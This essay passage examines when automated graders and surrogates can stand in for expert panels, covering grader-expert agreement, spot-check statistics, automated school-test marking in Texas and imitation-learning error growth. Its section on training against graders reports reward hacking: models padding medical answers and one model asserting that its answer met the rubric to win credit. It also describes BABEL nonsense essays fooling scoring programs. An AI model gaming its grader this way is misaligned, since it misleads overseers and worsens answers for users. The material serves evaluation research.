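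*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of jobs. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, 220 of them published, and the tasks include preparing a legal document or a financial spreadsheet. Experts in each occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which, and spent over an hour on each comparison. OpenAI also built an automated grader, based on GPT-5, to make the same comparisons.

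The grader agreed with an expert 65.7% of the time, and two experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time, counting a tie as half agreement with either side. The five-point gap is larger than it looks, because a grader that always picked the professional's work would have agreed with experts at least 52.4% of the time. Experts preferred that work to the best model's in 52.4% of comparisons, and more often when the model was weaker.

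The grader's makers exclude 12 of the 220 tasks. Some need internet access, and three software tasks need programming languages that the grader can't run. It also has trouble with certain fonts and with sounds other than speech. These exclusions are reasonable and clearly documented. A bigger concern is that the grader agreed less with experts about work by OpenAI's stronger models, possibly because models tend to favour their own output. A laboratory that used it to choose among its own models would be using it where it is least reliable. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts as the main method.

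Newer graders have been checked against human judgment on smaller samples. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) compared its grader's scores with people's on ten business-case assignments. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) used ten pairs of AI-written research reports, with five experts judging each pair. *L2-Bench* (2026), a test of skill in second-language teaching, used 326 criteria.

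| Grader | Measure | Grader and experts | Experts with each other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench | Macro F1 | 0.709 | About the same |
| GDPval | Agreement | 65.7% | 70.8% |
| Business cases | Scores within ten points | 40% | 46.7% |
| Research reports | Agreement | 68% | 58% |
| Language teaching | Kappa, or a similar measure | 0.746 | 0.362 |

The two numbers in the last row measure different things, as *L2-Bench* points out, so they don't show that the grader is far better than the experts. The grader's figure is how often it matches the majority of the raters, and a majority is less erratic than one person. Suppose each rater independently gives the right verdict 80% of the time. Two raters then agree on 68% of cases, while a perfect grader agrees with a single rater on 80% and with the majority of three on about 90%. The research-report grader's lead over the experts could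 have a similar cause, or it could be chance, since the true figure could be anywhere from 54% to 80%.

The business-case grader also gave scores 6.4 points higher than people did. When the human graders saw its scores, they called 96% of them acceptable or mainly acceptable, even though only 40% were within ten points of their own. People seem to readily accept scores that differ from the ones they would give, so asking experts to approve a grader's work is a weak test.

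A grader can also put answers in roughly the right order but be badly wrong about how many are good enough. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, compared 33 language-model grader set-ups with workers' ratings of AI answers to tasks from their own occupations. All 33 ordered answers better than chance. But workers found 61.1% of the answers acceptable without edits, while the graders' figures ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%. On a nine-point scale, Claude Opus 4.7 marked answers 3.2 points lower than workers did. Correcting the scores with some human ratings removed most of the average error, but the corrected scores still explained at most 8.5% of the variation in workers' ratings. Part of the unexplained variation is noise, since only one worker rated each answer.

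When workers rated two answers to the same task differently, the best grader matched their order only 65.8% of the time. A simple formula based on which words appear in an answer, trained on the workers' ratings, matched their order 64.3% of the time.

Rubrics can also be wrong for a particular place, as Watson's treatment advice was in Qingdao. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japanese medicine and compared them with a plain machine translation. On the criteria they had reworded, 17.7% of the grader's verdicts flipped. Running the grader a second time flipped 7.3%. Two Japanese physicians agreed on 75.6% of verdicts (kappa 0.51).

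### Higher scores, worse answers

All these checks use answers that nobody had optimised for the grader. The results can be very different once a company trains a model against the grader.

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, with a grader that checked its medical answers against rubrics and added up the points. The model's score on HealthBench's rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria that physicians had written and the training hadn't used, such as whether an emergency referral is clear.

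When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One criterion was that the reply should not bury the referral in a long text.

Adding up the points lets an answer make up for a serious omission with minor items. If a rubric has 30 equal criteria and one of them is to call an ambulance, an answer that leaves this out loses about 3% of the points and can earn them back with a reminder to drink water. The researchers tested this incentive by editing the untrained model's answers. Naming an extra relevant item, without discussing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, and recommending a needless high-risk test raised it by 0.3. Harmless rewording changed the reward by about a point, so the grader's scores barely distinguished either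 serious mistake from a change in wording.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separate two causes of reward hacking: the grader may misapply the rubric, or the rubric may leave out something important. They trained models with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and checked both graders' judgments with three leading models from different companies. In the medical training, of the criteria that the weak grader had newly marked as met, the share that all three checkers rejected grew from 39% to 65%. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

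A better grader therefore fixed much of the first problem but not the second. The three checkers preferred the medical model trained with the strong grader to the untrained one on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and only 9% to things it should avoid or get right. Listing the facts that belong in an answer is much easier than listing all the ways it could be misleading.

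In both studies, models rather than clinicians scored the trained models' answers, though the first study used physicians' criteria. In Mahmoud's study, the three checkers agreed with human graders about as well as human experts agree with one another. The damage also varied by field. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges with no rubric preferred the untrained model in medicine but the trained one in writing and dialogue.

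*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found Gao's curve in rubric training too. On a hard set of HealthBench questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training grader's score kept rising to 72%. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model learned to state that its answer met the rubric, and the grader sometimes gave it credit. The researchers responded by regrading such answers and requiring the grader to quote the text that satisfied each criterion.

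### Ensembles, drift limits and fresh labels

An ensemble uses several reward models and trusts an answer only if they all score it highly. If three models score an answer 8, 2 and 3, a cautious rule uses the 2. This helps when the models make different mistakes. Aouad and colleagues cite two studies of ensembles, and the title of one is a fair summary: ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Models that learned from the same comparisons will share many mistakes, just as a DAO's personal voting models would if they all ran on the same language model. Mahmoud's three checkers came from different companies, but with the same incomplete rubric they still rated the worse answers higher.

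Another approach limits how far the model can drift from the original, usually with a KL penalty during training. In Gao's experiment, the penalty improved the gold score no more than stopping earlier would have. Similarly, in the medical training, a larger penalty restored the physicians' score only when the model had stopped learning. A tight limit can also prevent real improvement. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) tested a range of penalties with one training method. The strongest gave a peak gold rating of 357 on an Elo scale, as used in chess, and the weakest gave 1,122. A limit is therefore useful only near the point where the gold score would start to fall, so developers need a way to estimate that point. Aouad's formula suggests letting KL grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so a hundred times as many comparisons would justify only about 4.6 more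 units of KL.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to decide when to stop training without using the checkers' scores. They gave the model the rubric, let it answer, and measured how likely it would have been to give the same answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, this likelihood peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the checkers' score. When the training grader was weak, its own score did not indicate when to stop.

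Changing how the rubric's criteria were combined into a score helped more than limiting drift, while shortening the answers by 42% did not help. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* grouped the criteria, gave credit for a group only if the answer met all of them, and cancelled that credit if the answer did something harmful, such as delaying urgent care. The physicians' score was then 36.8 instead of 26.0, with no loss on the rubrics. This was still well below the untrained model's 54.1, although that model earned its score with cautious answers that left out most of what the rubrics asked for.

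The remaining remedy is to go back to the panel partway through training. Its members compare the model's new answers, and a new reward model is trained on those comparisons before training continues. This deals with the distribution shift directly, because the panel now sees the strange answers that the old reward model scored highly. Iterated distillation and amplification also depends on repeated retraining, for much the same reason. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same distance into k rounds adds β · d · log k to the gold score. With the earlier values, β = 0.2 and d = 7.4, four rounds would add about 2.1 to a peak of 1.5.

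*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated iterated RLHF with a gold reward model in place of human raters. It found that over-optimisation shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and that the gains levelled off after about three rounds. Starting each round again from the original language model was the most reliable approach, though it left less room for improvement.

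Fresh labels are also expensive when the panelists are professionals. GDPval's experts needed over an hour for each comparison. If a reward model needs 2,000 comparisons before it does much better than chance, as Gao's did, each round would take more than 2,000 hours of expert time. Current language models start with far more information about medicine or law than Gao's small reward models had, so they may need many fewer comparisons.

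## When a surrogate can be trusted

Fresh expert labels are expensive, so users of a surrogate must decide how far to trust it between checks. The cases so far suggest seven conditions for trusting it, which the table lists alongside cases that lacked them.

| Condition | A case without it |
| --- | --- |
| The panel is consistent enough to copy | Two Deep Funding jurors often disagreed about which core project was more valuable |
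| The surrogate sees what the panel uses | Case summaries left out that a patient was frail, and language models disagreed with the tumour board |
| New cases, and the panel for them, resemble those in training | Watson copied New York doctors and matched a board in Qingdao on 54.5% of stomach cancers |
| The panel checks a random sample that nobody knows in advance | The Manipal board reviewed only its disagreements with Watson, which could only raise agreement |
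| Rare and costly decisions get enough checks | Watson recommended bevacizumab for a man with severe bleeding, a mistake that an average agreement rate would hide |
| Nobody is working hard to please the surrogate | Training against a grader raised a medical model's score while its answers got worse by physicians' criteria |
| Doubtful or high-stakes cases go to the panel, and people can appeal | UB Songdo Hospital had no cancer specialists to ask, and its doctors followed Watson nearly 100% of the time |

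These conditions concern only whether the surrogate matches the panel, so a program like the one at St George's could meet all seven and still discriminate.

Texas has put several of the conditions into written rules and publishes the results. Since December 2023, a computer program trained on answers that people had already marked has marked most of the written answers in the state's school tests, known as STAAR. *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) reports an official estimate that marking everything by hand would cost another $15 million to $20 million a year. *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* (Texas Education Agency, 2024) covers 9.7 million answers from one round of reading tests. The program alone marked about 72% of them, and people marked the rest.

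### The reliability ceiling

When panel members disagree with one another, even a perfect surrogate will disagree with some of them. Two Deep Funding jurors agreed on 63% of pairs of core projects, according to kronosapiens, a volunteer on the project. Suppose each juror independently picks the majority's favourite with probability p. Two jurors agree if both pick it or neither does, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.63

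and p is about 0.75. A surrogate that always knew the majority's favourite would therefore match a single juror on only about 75% of pairs. A funder who insisted on 90% agreement would have to reject a perfect surrogate.

The calculation assumes that jurors decide independently, that they are all equally likely to side with the majority, and that all pairs are equally hard. Real pairs vary in difficulty, which lowers the ceiling. If all the jurors agree on 26% of pairs and vote at random on the rest, two jurors still agree 63% of the time, but a perfect surrogate matches a juror only 63% of the time rather than 75%. But if jurors have consistent leanings, a surrogate that knows which juror is voting could do better than 75%. The margin of error on the 63% alone puts the ceiling between about 57% and 85%.

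A funder can raise the ceiling on agreement by paying for more jurors. When p is 0.75, a perfect surrogate would match the majority of three jurors about 85% of the time and the majority of five about 90%.

On some questions, the Texas program is so close to its ceiling that better software could hardly improve on it. On one grade 8 question, which readers marked right or wrong, two human readers agreed on 89.7% of answers. The same formula gives a ceiling of about 94.5%, though the true ceiling is slightly higher because an expert settled some of the human disagreements. The program matched the human mark on 93.5% of answers.

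Across all the short-answer questions, the program's marks matched the human marks 87.1% of the time, while two human readers' marks matched 84.8% of the time. As with the language-teaching grader, this doesn't mean the program is a better reader than a person.

Test designers can also take the readers' inconsistency out of the measurement, as Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, explain. They estimate how well a program predicts the average mark an answer would get from a very large number of readers:

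correlation with the average reader = (correlation with one reader) / √(correlation between two readers)

On one writing task, two readers' marks had a correlation of 0.82. The program's correlation with the average reader was 0.99, which implies about 0.90 with a single reader. This method requires some answers marked by two people, but it is worth using because the usual measures can mislead. Casabianca and colleagues mention a task on which the program had a kappa of 0.86, yet its squared error was only 25% lower than that from giving everyone the average mark.

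### How many spot checks are enough

Suppose the grants committee reads 400 randomly chosen applications and disagrees with the surrogate on 8% of them. The margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92 / 400) = 0.027

or 2.7 percentage points, so the true rate of disagreement is probably between 5.3% and 10.7%. That is precise enough for most decisions about whether to use the surrogate at all.

A random sample of 400 applications gives little information about how well the surrogate handles rare cases. Suppose 8 of the 400 propose research on children, and the surrogate gets all eight right. If its true error rate on such applications were 31%, it would still get eight in a row right about 5% of the time (0.69⁸), so the committee can't rule out an error rate of nearly a third. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 checks without a mistake. If such applications make up 2% of the total,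 a purely random sample would need about 15,000 applications to include 300 of them, and the committee has only 10,000.

The committee can avoid much of this problem by deliberately checking more applications of the rare kind. Suppose a larger programme supplied enough applications to check 200 on research with children and 200 on everything else. If the surrogate made no mistakes on the first group, the upper limit on its error rate there would fall from 31% to 1.5%, while the margin of error for the other applications would widen from 2.7 points to 3.8. But somebody has to think of the rare kind beforehand. A hospital testing Watson would have needed to pick out patients with severe bleeding before it knew they were a problem.

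A small check can miss a rare fault. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) reports that a technical fault in 2025 gave the wrong score to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays in the Massachusetts state tests. A random check of 400 essays would have had a 47% chance of including none of the wrongly scored ones.

How the cases are chosen matters as much as how many there are. The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reports that Dallas schools asked for human rescoring of 5,420 tests, and 35% came back with higher scores. According to the state, districts typically submit only tests with a reasonable chance of gaining marks, and a review can't lower a score, so the 35% doesn't show how often the scoring program was wrong overall.

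Human readers also disagree about essays. In Texas's random sample from 2024, two readers gave different marks for an essay's ideas 31% to 40% of the time, depending on the grade level. If half of the differing second marks were higher, a fresh reader would raise 16% to 20% of the marks even if a person had given all of them. In 2026, reviewers raised about 21% of the 64,489 scores that Texas schools challenged. Menchaca reports that people had given 42% of the original marks that went up. A Texas court that rejected a lawsuit over the program noted that a rescore shows whether two graders agree, but not which of them was right.

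The third-grade results from 2025 are harder to explain by ordinary disagreement. Scores rose on about 70% of the third-grade tests that schools across the state submitted. In Dallas, 85% of the scores rose, and nearly 40% rose by at least four points out of ten. The marking of that essay probably went wrong, but only a random sample of third-grade essays would show how widespread the problem was.

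In Texas, human readers mark a random sample of about 10% of answers without seeing the program's marks. But the sample leaves out essays that the program automatically gives zero, such as those of eight words or fewer and those that mostly copy the reading passage. In 2024 these made up about 10% of essays, or more than 300,000. The zeros are probably right in nearly every case, but the sample can't be used to confirm that.

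A surrogate also has to be checked against real panel decisions. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tested a model judge on 54 directories of code, but human experts had scored only 15 of them. A model calibrated on the experts' scores had labelled the other 39, so most of the test measured agreement with another surrogate, which the paper acknowledges is a weakness. Even if a judge matched all 15 human scores, its true error rate could still be as high as about 18%.

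### Correcting an average

Sometimes an institution only needs an overall figure, such as the share of 10,000 applications that its committee would pass in a first screening. The 400 spot checks give an honest but imprecise answer. The surrogate's decisions on the other 9,600 give a precise answer that may be wrong. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two:

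estimate = (surrogate's average on the unread cases) − (surrogate's average − panel's average on the spot checks)

Suppose the committee passes 50% of the 400 applications it reads, and the surrogate passes 54% of the same ones. The surrogate's pass rate is 4 points too high. If it passes 56% of the unread applications, the corrected estimate of the committee's pass rate on them is 56 − 4 = 52%.

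The margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of the differences / 400 + variance of the surrogate's decisions / 9,600)

where a difference is the surrogate's decision minus the committee's, with a pass counting as 1 and a rejection as 0. Suppose they disagree on 32 of the 400 applications, with the surrogate too generous on 24 and too strict on 8. The margin is then 2.9 points. Without the surrogate it would be 4.9, and the committee would have to read about 1,130 applications to get it down to 2.9.

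The method helps less when one answer is rare. The right-hand column below applies the same 32 disagreements to a funding decision, where the committee approves only 8% of cases.

| | Screening | Funding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Committee says yes, 400 spot checks | 50% | 8% |
| Surrogate says yes, same 400 | 54% | 12% |
| Surrogate says yes, other 9,600 | 56% | 13% |
| Estimate from the spot checks alone | 50% ± 4.9 | 8% ± 2.7 |
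| Corrected estimate | 52% ± 2.9 | 9% ± 2.8 |
| Corrected estimate with a tuned weight | 51.6% ± 2.8 | 8.5% ± 2.2 |

For funding, the corrected estimate is slightly less precise than the spot checks alone, even though the surrogate agrees with the committee 92% of the time in both columns. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by multiplying the surrogate's decisions by a weight, λ, wherever they appear in the formula. Setting λ to 0 removes the surrogate's influence, and setting it to 1 gives the original formula. The best λ here is about 0.8 for screening and 0.46 for funding. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the surrogate is biased.

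Leaving out the correction can be badly misleading. Treating the surrogate's 9,600 screening decisions as real ones would give an estimate of 56%, with a margin of error of only 1 point, when the corrected estimate is 52%. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that researchers who plan a study this way will collect too few real labels, and gives formulas for how many they need.

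Another approach uses the surrogate's two error rates to correct its overall pass rate. In the screening example, the surrogate passes 96% of the applications that the committee would pass and 12% of those it would reject. If the surrogate passes 56% of the unread applications, the share the committee would pass is (0.56 − 0.12) / (0.96 − 0.12), or about 52% again. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses both rates in a more elaborate estimate, which can also account for a judge being more reliable on some kinds of case than others.

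The basic method of Angelopoulos and colleagues assumes that the spot checks and the unread cases come from the same pool, and that the surrogate wasn't trained on the spot checks. The second requirement is awkward for a committee that has only 400 decisions for both training and checking. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, offer a way to use every decision for both. The committee could divide the decisions into ten parts, train ten surrogates on nine parts each, and measure each surrogate's errors on the part left out of its training. They found that this consistently gave more precise results than setting some of the decisions aside for training.

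All these methods correct an average and leave the individual decisions alone. An applicant whom the surrogate wrongly screened out stays out.

### How much labelling a model judge can save

AI companies often use one language model to judge another's answers, then correct the result with a few human labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how many labels this can save. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones, then even with unlimited judgments from the model, each real label is worth at most

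1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels without a judge. For the surrogate in the screening example, ρ² is 0.71, so each committee decision is worth up to about 3.5. In the funding example ρ² is 0.33, and each decision is worth up to 1.5.

They then proved that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge's scores are right no more often than the answers it is judging. Such a judge can therefore at best halve the number of real labels needed, however many judgments it makes.

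For example, suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 questions right, and a judge correctly grades 950 of the 1,000 answers. The judge flags all 50 wrong answers but also flags 50 right ones. Only half of the flagged answers are wrong, so a person still has to check them. For estimating the model's accuracy, each real label combined with the judge's grades gives as much information as about 1.9 real labels without the judge.

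The theorem assumes right-or-wrong scores, labels from a random sample, an estimate that is unbiased whatever the judge's faults, and a judge that is right at least half the time. A similar limit holds if the judge gives probabilities instead of verdicts. The limit loosens when judging is easier than answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, each label could be worth up to four labels used without the judge.

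In experiments on multiple-choice questions and chatbot answers, a judge that gave plain verdicts more than doubled the value of a label only when a leading model judged a much weaker one. Those models are all old now, but better ones don't remove the problem, because a company evaluating the best model in the world usually has no better model to judge it.

The theorem also applies to panels, because it holds whichever answer counts as "right". The committee in the funding example rejects 92% of applications, so a program that rejected everything would agree with it 92% of the time. A surrogate that does no better than this can at most halve the number of spot checks. For PowerDAO, where approving everything beat GPT-4-mini, the same arithmetic gives a reduction of about 3%.

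High agreement guarantees neither a saving nor a correct ranking. Dorner and colleagues show that at any level of agreement below 100%, the judge's scores can be useless for estimating the true average. A judge that agrees with the truth 92% of the time can overrate one model by 8 points and underrate another by 8, so an uncorrected judge is certain to rank two models correctly only if they are more than 16 points apart.

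### Deferral and appeal

A deferral rule sends a case to the panel when the surrogate's confidence is low or a mistake would be costly. Suppose a panel decision costs $50, a wrong decision costs $1,000, and the panel is always right. Deferring then saves money on average whenever the surrogate's chance of being wrong is above 5%. If a wrong decision costs $100,000, the threshold drops to 0.05%. Confirming that a surrogate's confidence is accurate to that level would take an unrealistic number of spot checks, so it is safer to send the panel every case of that type.

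Sending cases to the panel when the surrogate's confidence is low assumes that the surrogate makes more mistakes on those cases and that the panel does better on them. Texas has measured both for its program that marks students' answers. A second model uses patterns in the program's outputs to predict whether its mark will match a human's, and people mark the 10% of answers with the lowest confidence. The state applied this rule before and after retraining the program, so it covered about 16% of answers in all.

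| Short answers, 2024 | Random sample | Low confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Program agrees with the human mark | 87.1% | 72.5% |
| Two human readers agree | 84.8% | 78.9% |

The rule finds harder answers, and the program loses more accuracy on them than people do. But the rule misses most of the disagreements between the program and a human reader. If the random sample is representative, a little over a third of these disagreements are among the low-confidence answers, and the program is fairly confident in the rest.

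The confidence model also learned from past answers, so both it and the program can be wrong about a new kind of answer. Texas reduces this risk by retraining on answers from the current year's tests, and it has separate rules for sending odd-looking answers to experts. When an answer was full of words missing from the program's training data, experts gave it zero 97% to 100% of the time, and the state may stop sending them such answers. When the program's mark looked unusual, the experts' marks covered the whole range, so their review was more useful.

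Deferral also complicates testing. Dorner and colleagues point out that a judge that abstains on some answers can introduce a new bias, because the answers it skips may be better or worse than the rest. Any overall figure therefore has to include the panel's decisions on the deferred cases.

Texas now also considers the stakes when deciding which essays people should re-mark. From December 2025, people automatically re-mark an essay if the student is one point short of the next performance level, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*. State law requires something similar from the 2027–28 school year. KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026) reports that the rule affected 23% of reading tests in grades 3 to 8 in one San Antonio district. Because the rule covers only students just below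 a level, it doesn't correct errors that narrowly lifted students into one.

Appeals can catch some of the errors that deferral misses. One Dallas high school asked for 59 tests to be rescored in 2025. Scores rose on 22, and seven students moved from failing to passing. The state charges $50 for a review that leaves the score unchanged, and the school's principal doubted that many of its mostly low-income families would risk the money. The district paid instead. At that price, the unsuccessful requests in 2026 would have cost Texas schools about $2.6 million. An appeal system that depends on money and persistence protects some students much better than others, so an institution relying on one should at least make it free.

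### Acceptance rules for essay scoring

Essay scoring is unusual in having widely used rules for when a program is good enough. Williamson, Xi and Breyer proposed them in 2012. The rules use weighted kappa, which counts a two-point disagreement four times as heavily as a one-point disagreement. The table compares the rules' thresholds with the Texas results from the 2024 random sample.

| Measure | Threshold | Texas, 2024 |
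| --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted kappa, program and human mark | At least 0.70 | 0.81 to 0.92 on essays |
| Drop in kappa compared with two human readers | Less than 0.10 | At most 0.04 on short answers |
| Difference in average mark, in standard deviations | Less than 0.15 | At most 0.10 on essays and 0.13 on short answers |

The 0.70 threshold rests on the idea that the program should account for about half of the variation in marks, since 0.7² is 0.49. That is a low standard for an individual student. Even with kappas of 0.86 to 0.92 for an essay's ideas, the program gave exactly the human mark, on a scale from 0 to 6, only 49% to 59% of the time. It was off by two points or more on 7% to 13% of essays. (Human readers vary too, so the program isn't to blame for all of this.)

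The rule about the drop in kappa is fair because it allows for the reliability ceiling. Used alone, though, it would let a poor program pass wherever the human readers were inconsistent. If two readers had a kappa of only 0.50, a program with a kappa of 0.41 would still pass. An institution therefore needs a minimum standard as well, and if the panel can't meet it, the institution should improve the panel before training a program to copy it.

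Williamson, Xi and Breyer wrote their guidelines for programs that complement human marking in high-stakes tests. Such tests usually rely on a second human reader to keep the human marks reliable. In Texas, two people read every essay sent for human marking, and an expert steps in if their marks differ by more than a point. A second person reads 25% of the short answers sent for human marking. But most answers get no human reader, so Texas relies more heavily on its program than a system that uses one only to check a person's marks.

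The guidelines also call for checking how a program affects different groups of students. Texas repeats its tests by sex, race, poverty and whether students are still learning English. Nearly all the questions passed for every group. One of the eight two-point questions failed for boys, and one failed for English learners. These checks are useful for finding whether the program treats a group differently than human readers do, but they can't detect a bias it shares with them.

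The thresholds also don't show whether a program can resist people who are trying to fool it. Les Perelman built BABEL, a program that turns three keywords into pages of meaningless prose full of obscure words. According to *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (2020), he showed in 2014 that e-rater, a program that marks GRE essays, consistently gave BABEL essays 5 or 6 out of 6. *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat! Interpreting Automatic Essay Scoring Mechanism* (2020) tested two neural networks on a BABEL essay, and they gave it 22 and 18 out of 30.

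Researchers disagree about why this happens. Perelman thought that rare words earned marks. But *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021) found no evidence for that, and in the 2020 experiment one of the networks marked down "legerdemain" and rewarded "celebration". The 2021 study did find that the programs it tested gave credit for the claim that the world is flat if it came at the start of an essay.

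Ordinary spot checks are unlikely to expose this weakness, because few students hand in nonsense. If one essay in 1,000 is nonsense and the program gets every one wrong, overall agreement falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. Once students hear that nonsense works, many more may try it. If an essay has too many unfamiliar words, Texas sends it to a person. That might catch some BABEL essays, but nonsense made of common words could get through.

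*Transformer-based Joint Modelling for Automatic Essay Scoring and Off-Topic Detection* (2024) trained a single model to mark essays and detect irrelevant ones. The model still had trouble with answers that contained many sentences from speeches or repeated only a few sentences. Testers have to write bad essays themselves to find such weaknesses before students do.

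## How errors grow over time

A surrogate that does well on a spot check in its first year may do much worse by its fifth. Most mistakes don't cause this decline, because they don't make later cases harder to judge. Their number grows only in proportion to the number of cases. For example, a grants surrogate that disagrees with its committee on 8% of applications will make about 790 mistakes in 9,900 applications and about 1,580 in twice as many.

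Some of the surrogate's mistakes lead to later ones, because they can change the next case it has to judge, the data its successor learns from, or even the panel's opinions.

### When one decision leads to the next

Suppose a hospital lets a surrogate choose a cancer patient's treatment every month. In March it picks a drug that the tumour board would never have given. By April the patient has side effects and test results that hardly appear in the board's records, because the board's choices rarely lead to them. The surrogate was trained on those records, so it is now more likely to make another mistake, and a second mistake makes the case even less like the ones in its training data.

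Let T be the number of linked decisions, and let ε be the surrogate's error rate on the cases that the expert's own decisions lead to. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that if one bad decision adds a loss of at most 1, the surrogate's expected extra loss can be as high as T²ε. The T is squared because a mistake can happen at any of T steps, and each mistake can spoil up to T steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that losses do grow this way in some problems.

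The table shows the expected number of wrong decisions for a surrogate with an error rate of 1%. In the third column, every decision after the first mistake is also wrong.

| Linked decisions (T) | Mistakes stay separate (Tε) | First mistake spoils the rest | Upper limit (T²ε) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 40 | 0.4 | 7.2 | 16 |

In the third column, four times as many decisions produce about 14 times as many mistakes. A test on the board's past patients would still show 99% agreement in every row, because those patients received only the board's treatments.

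Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation). The first surrogate learns from the expert's decisions. It then makes decisions itself, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the right choice. A new surrogate learns from the old and new labels, and the process repeats. The expected extra loss is roughly uTε, where u is the most that one wrong decision can add to the loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 2, a surrogate with a 1% error rate has an expected extra loss of about 0.8 over 40 decisions, instead of 7.2.

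This result assumes that the expert labels every situation the researchers collect and that the number of rounds grows roughly with T. It also assumes that some surrogate of the chosen type can do well on both the expert's situations and its own (ε now means its error on this mixture, which may be higher than before). Most importantly, the expert must be able to recover from the surrogate's mistakes. If the drug in March does permanent damage, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than the original one.

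In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a program trained only on a person's laps kept falling off the track, however many laps it was given, because the laps were too similar to teach it how to recover. After 15 rounds of DAgger, it stopped falling off. In a Mario game, a program trained only on an expert's play often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the program hadn't learned to get past them from up close. DAgger helped much less with reading handwritten words one letter at a time, where it raised accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%. The previous letter was only a small part of that program's input, so a mistake on one letter had little effect on the next.

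Growth with T² may also be avoidable without going back to the expert. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that the model's shortfall relative to the expert can grow at most in proportion to T when it is trained with log loss, a common method that penalizes a model for giving a low probability to the expert's actual choice. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall as a share of the possible score did not grow with the length of the task. But the proof assumes that the expert always makes the same choice in the same situation and that training could produce an exact copy of the expert. Panel members disagree with one another, and surrogates often don't see everything the panel saw. For experts whose choices vary, the paper also shows that growth with T² is unavoidable in the worst case, unless mistakes are recoverable.

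Language-model agents have revived interest in the problem because they carry out long tasks in many steps. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) has a student model and its teacher share control while collecting training data. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025), the student starts a task and the expert model finishes it. Teacher labels are also expensive, and *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) studies how to allocate a limited number of them. It cites evidence that a student can get better at predicting the teacher's choices on the teacher's own runs without getting better at the task. A surrogate tested only on the panel's old cases may have the same problem.

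*Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) finds that a common explanation for these failures is incomplete. According to that explanation, the student's mistakes lead to situations so odd that even the teacher's judgment becomes unreliable. In the paper's experiments, the teacher took over in situations late in the student's runs where the two disagreed most. The teacher could still finish the task and did better than the student in every environment. A panel may similarly be able to judge the odd cases its surrogate creates, if someone consults it.

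A funder or an admissions office rarely makes 40 linked decisions about one person. But if it retrains its surrogate every year, this year's decisions affect what next year's version can learn.

### Rejections that nobody can check

A funder could try to improve on its panel by training the surrogate on results, such as which projects succeeded. But only funded projects have results. If the surrogate rejects a project that would have succeeded, nobody finds out, so retraining can't correct the mistake.

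Suppose half of all proposed projects in soil science and half of those in dentistry would succeed, and the funder supports any project with an estimated chance above 40%. The surrogate estimates 70% for soil science and 20% for dentistry. The funder supports the soil science projects, half of them fail, and retraining on those results lowers the estimate to 50%. The funder never supports the dentistry projects, so their estimate stays at 20%. Because retraining corrects the overestimates but not the underestimates, a surrogate that starts with equal numbers of both will come to underestimate projects' chances overall.

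D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes a general difficulty called the selective labels problem, in which the data for judging a new system come from the decisions of the old system it is supposed to improve on.

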